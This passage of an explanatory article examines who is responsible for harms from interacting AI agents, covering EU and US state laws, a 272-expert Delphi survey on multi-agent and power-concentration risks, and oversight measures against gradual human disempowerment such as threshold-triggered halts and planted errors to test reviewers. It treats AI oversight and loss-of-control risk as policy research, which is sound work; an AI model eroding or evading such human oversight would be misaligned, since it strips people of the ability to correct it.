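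The EU's AI Act mentions interaction more directly. Developers of high-risk systems must make them as resilient as possible to errors that arise from interaction with other systems. After release, they must also monitor how their systems interact with other AI, where relevant. But the EU has postponed the main high-risk duties, so they don't yet apply in December 2026. The duties also fall on each developer separately, so nobody has to examine the whole group of interacting systems.

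Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred companies from arguing in court, as a defense, that their AI caused a harm autonomously. They can still argue that their AI didn't cause the harm, as each of the twenty firms would. Another California law, AB 325, restricts shared pricing software that uses competitors' data. It comes closest to regulating harms that arise from interaction, but it may not cover sellers that use separate agents.

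California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Many small harms over ten years would not fit this definition, however large their total. New York's RAISE Act, which also regulates developers of advanced models, does not take effect until January 2027, according to WXXI News.

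### What 272 experts thought

Experts also disagree about who should be responsible for multi-agent risks. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants see each other's anonymous ratings and reasons and can then change their own. The survey covered 24 risks, including multi-agent risks. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

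On average, the experts gave every risk at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if companies and governments took practical measures against it. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, so a bad enough market crash would count. These figures are opinions, not measured frequencies. Experts who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried, and specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than experienced forecasters do.

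For most risks, the experts assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered users and the public the most vulnerable, but assigned them much less responsibility.

They disagreed about whether companies that provide computing power or data should be responsible for multi-agent risks. Saeri and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to differences in values. More evidence wouldn't settle whether liability belongs with those closest to the harm or those further up the supply chain.

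The survey's definition of responsibility may have added to the disagreement because it combined a duty to act, the ability to act, and a causal contribution to the harm. In the server example, the firms cause the load but the operator is best able to limit it, and a single rating can't show which part of the definition an expert had in mind. The survey also had no separate category for companies that run marketplaces or other places where agents meet. The survey's results are therefore weaker evidence of who should pay for a particular crash than of experts' wish for developers and governments to do more.

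When several parties share responsibility, they may all guard against the same failure, or each may wait for the others to act. Saeri and colleagues warn that competition might weaken the protection that both developers and governments provide, because companies under pressure to move fast also have a reason to lobby for weaker rules.

### Measures against slow loss of influence

Most of these measures are designed for sudden failures. If a company lawfully replaces ten clerks with agents, there may be no incident to report and no legally recognised loss to sue over.

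Automatic halts could work for slow changes if they were triggered by how far a change has gone rather than how fast it is happening. Suppose a government hands over to agents 1% of the decisions people still make every month. After five years, people make only 55% of decisions. A halt triggered by a 10% drop within a month would never stop this, but one triggered when people make less than 70% of decisions would stop it after three years.

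Such a rule would be hard to apply. Agent records could help to count decisions, but somebody would have to decide how much more a prison sentence counts than a parking permit. People who approve whatever an agent suggests would also count as making decisions. And the government would have to keep enough trained staff to take over again, or it couldn't enforce the rule when it needed to.

Reid and colleagues suggest reserving some decisions for people, so that they stay skilled enough to oversee the rest. They also suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers notice them. If reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted errors one year and only 60 the next, their manager gets a warning before a real mistake does serious damage. Planting errors is one of the few measures that could detect a slow harm early and cheaply.

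Having people decide some cases for practice protects their skills better than their bargaining power. A clerk who decides only 5% of cases has little leverage in a strike. Using several AI suppliers also does little for workers' bargaining power. It prevents any one company from controlling all the replacements, but systems from five companies can replace workers as thoroughly as systems from one.

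Experts in the Delphi study estimated an 18% chance that the concentration of power through AI would cause a catastrophe by 2030, falling only to 11% with practical measures. Saeri and colleagues argue that safeguards built into models can't solve such problems, which call for competition policy, labour protections and changes in how governments work. Their argument relies partly on *Gradual Disempowerment*, so it doesn't independently support that paper. They also note that survey respondents may find gradual social change harder to picture than an attack, so the experts may have underestimated the slower risks.
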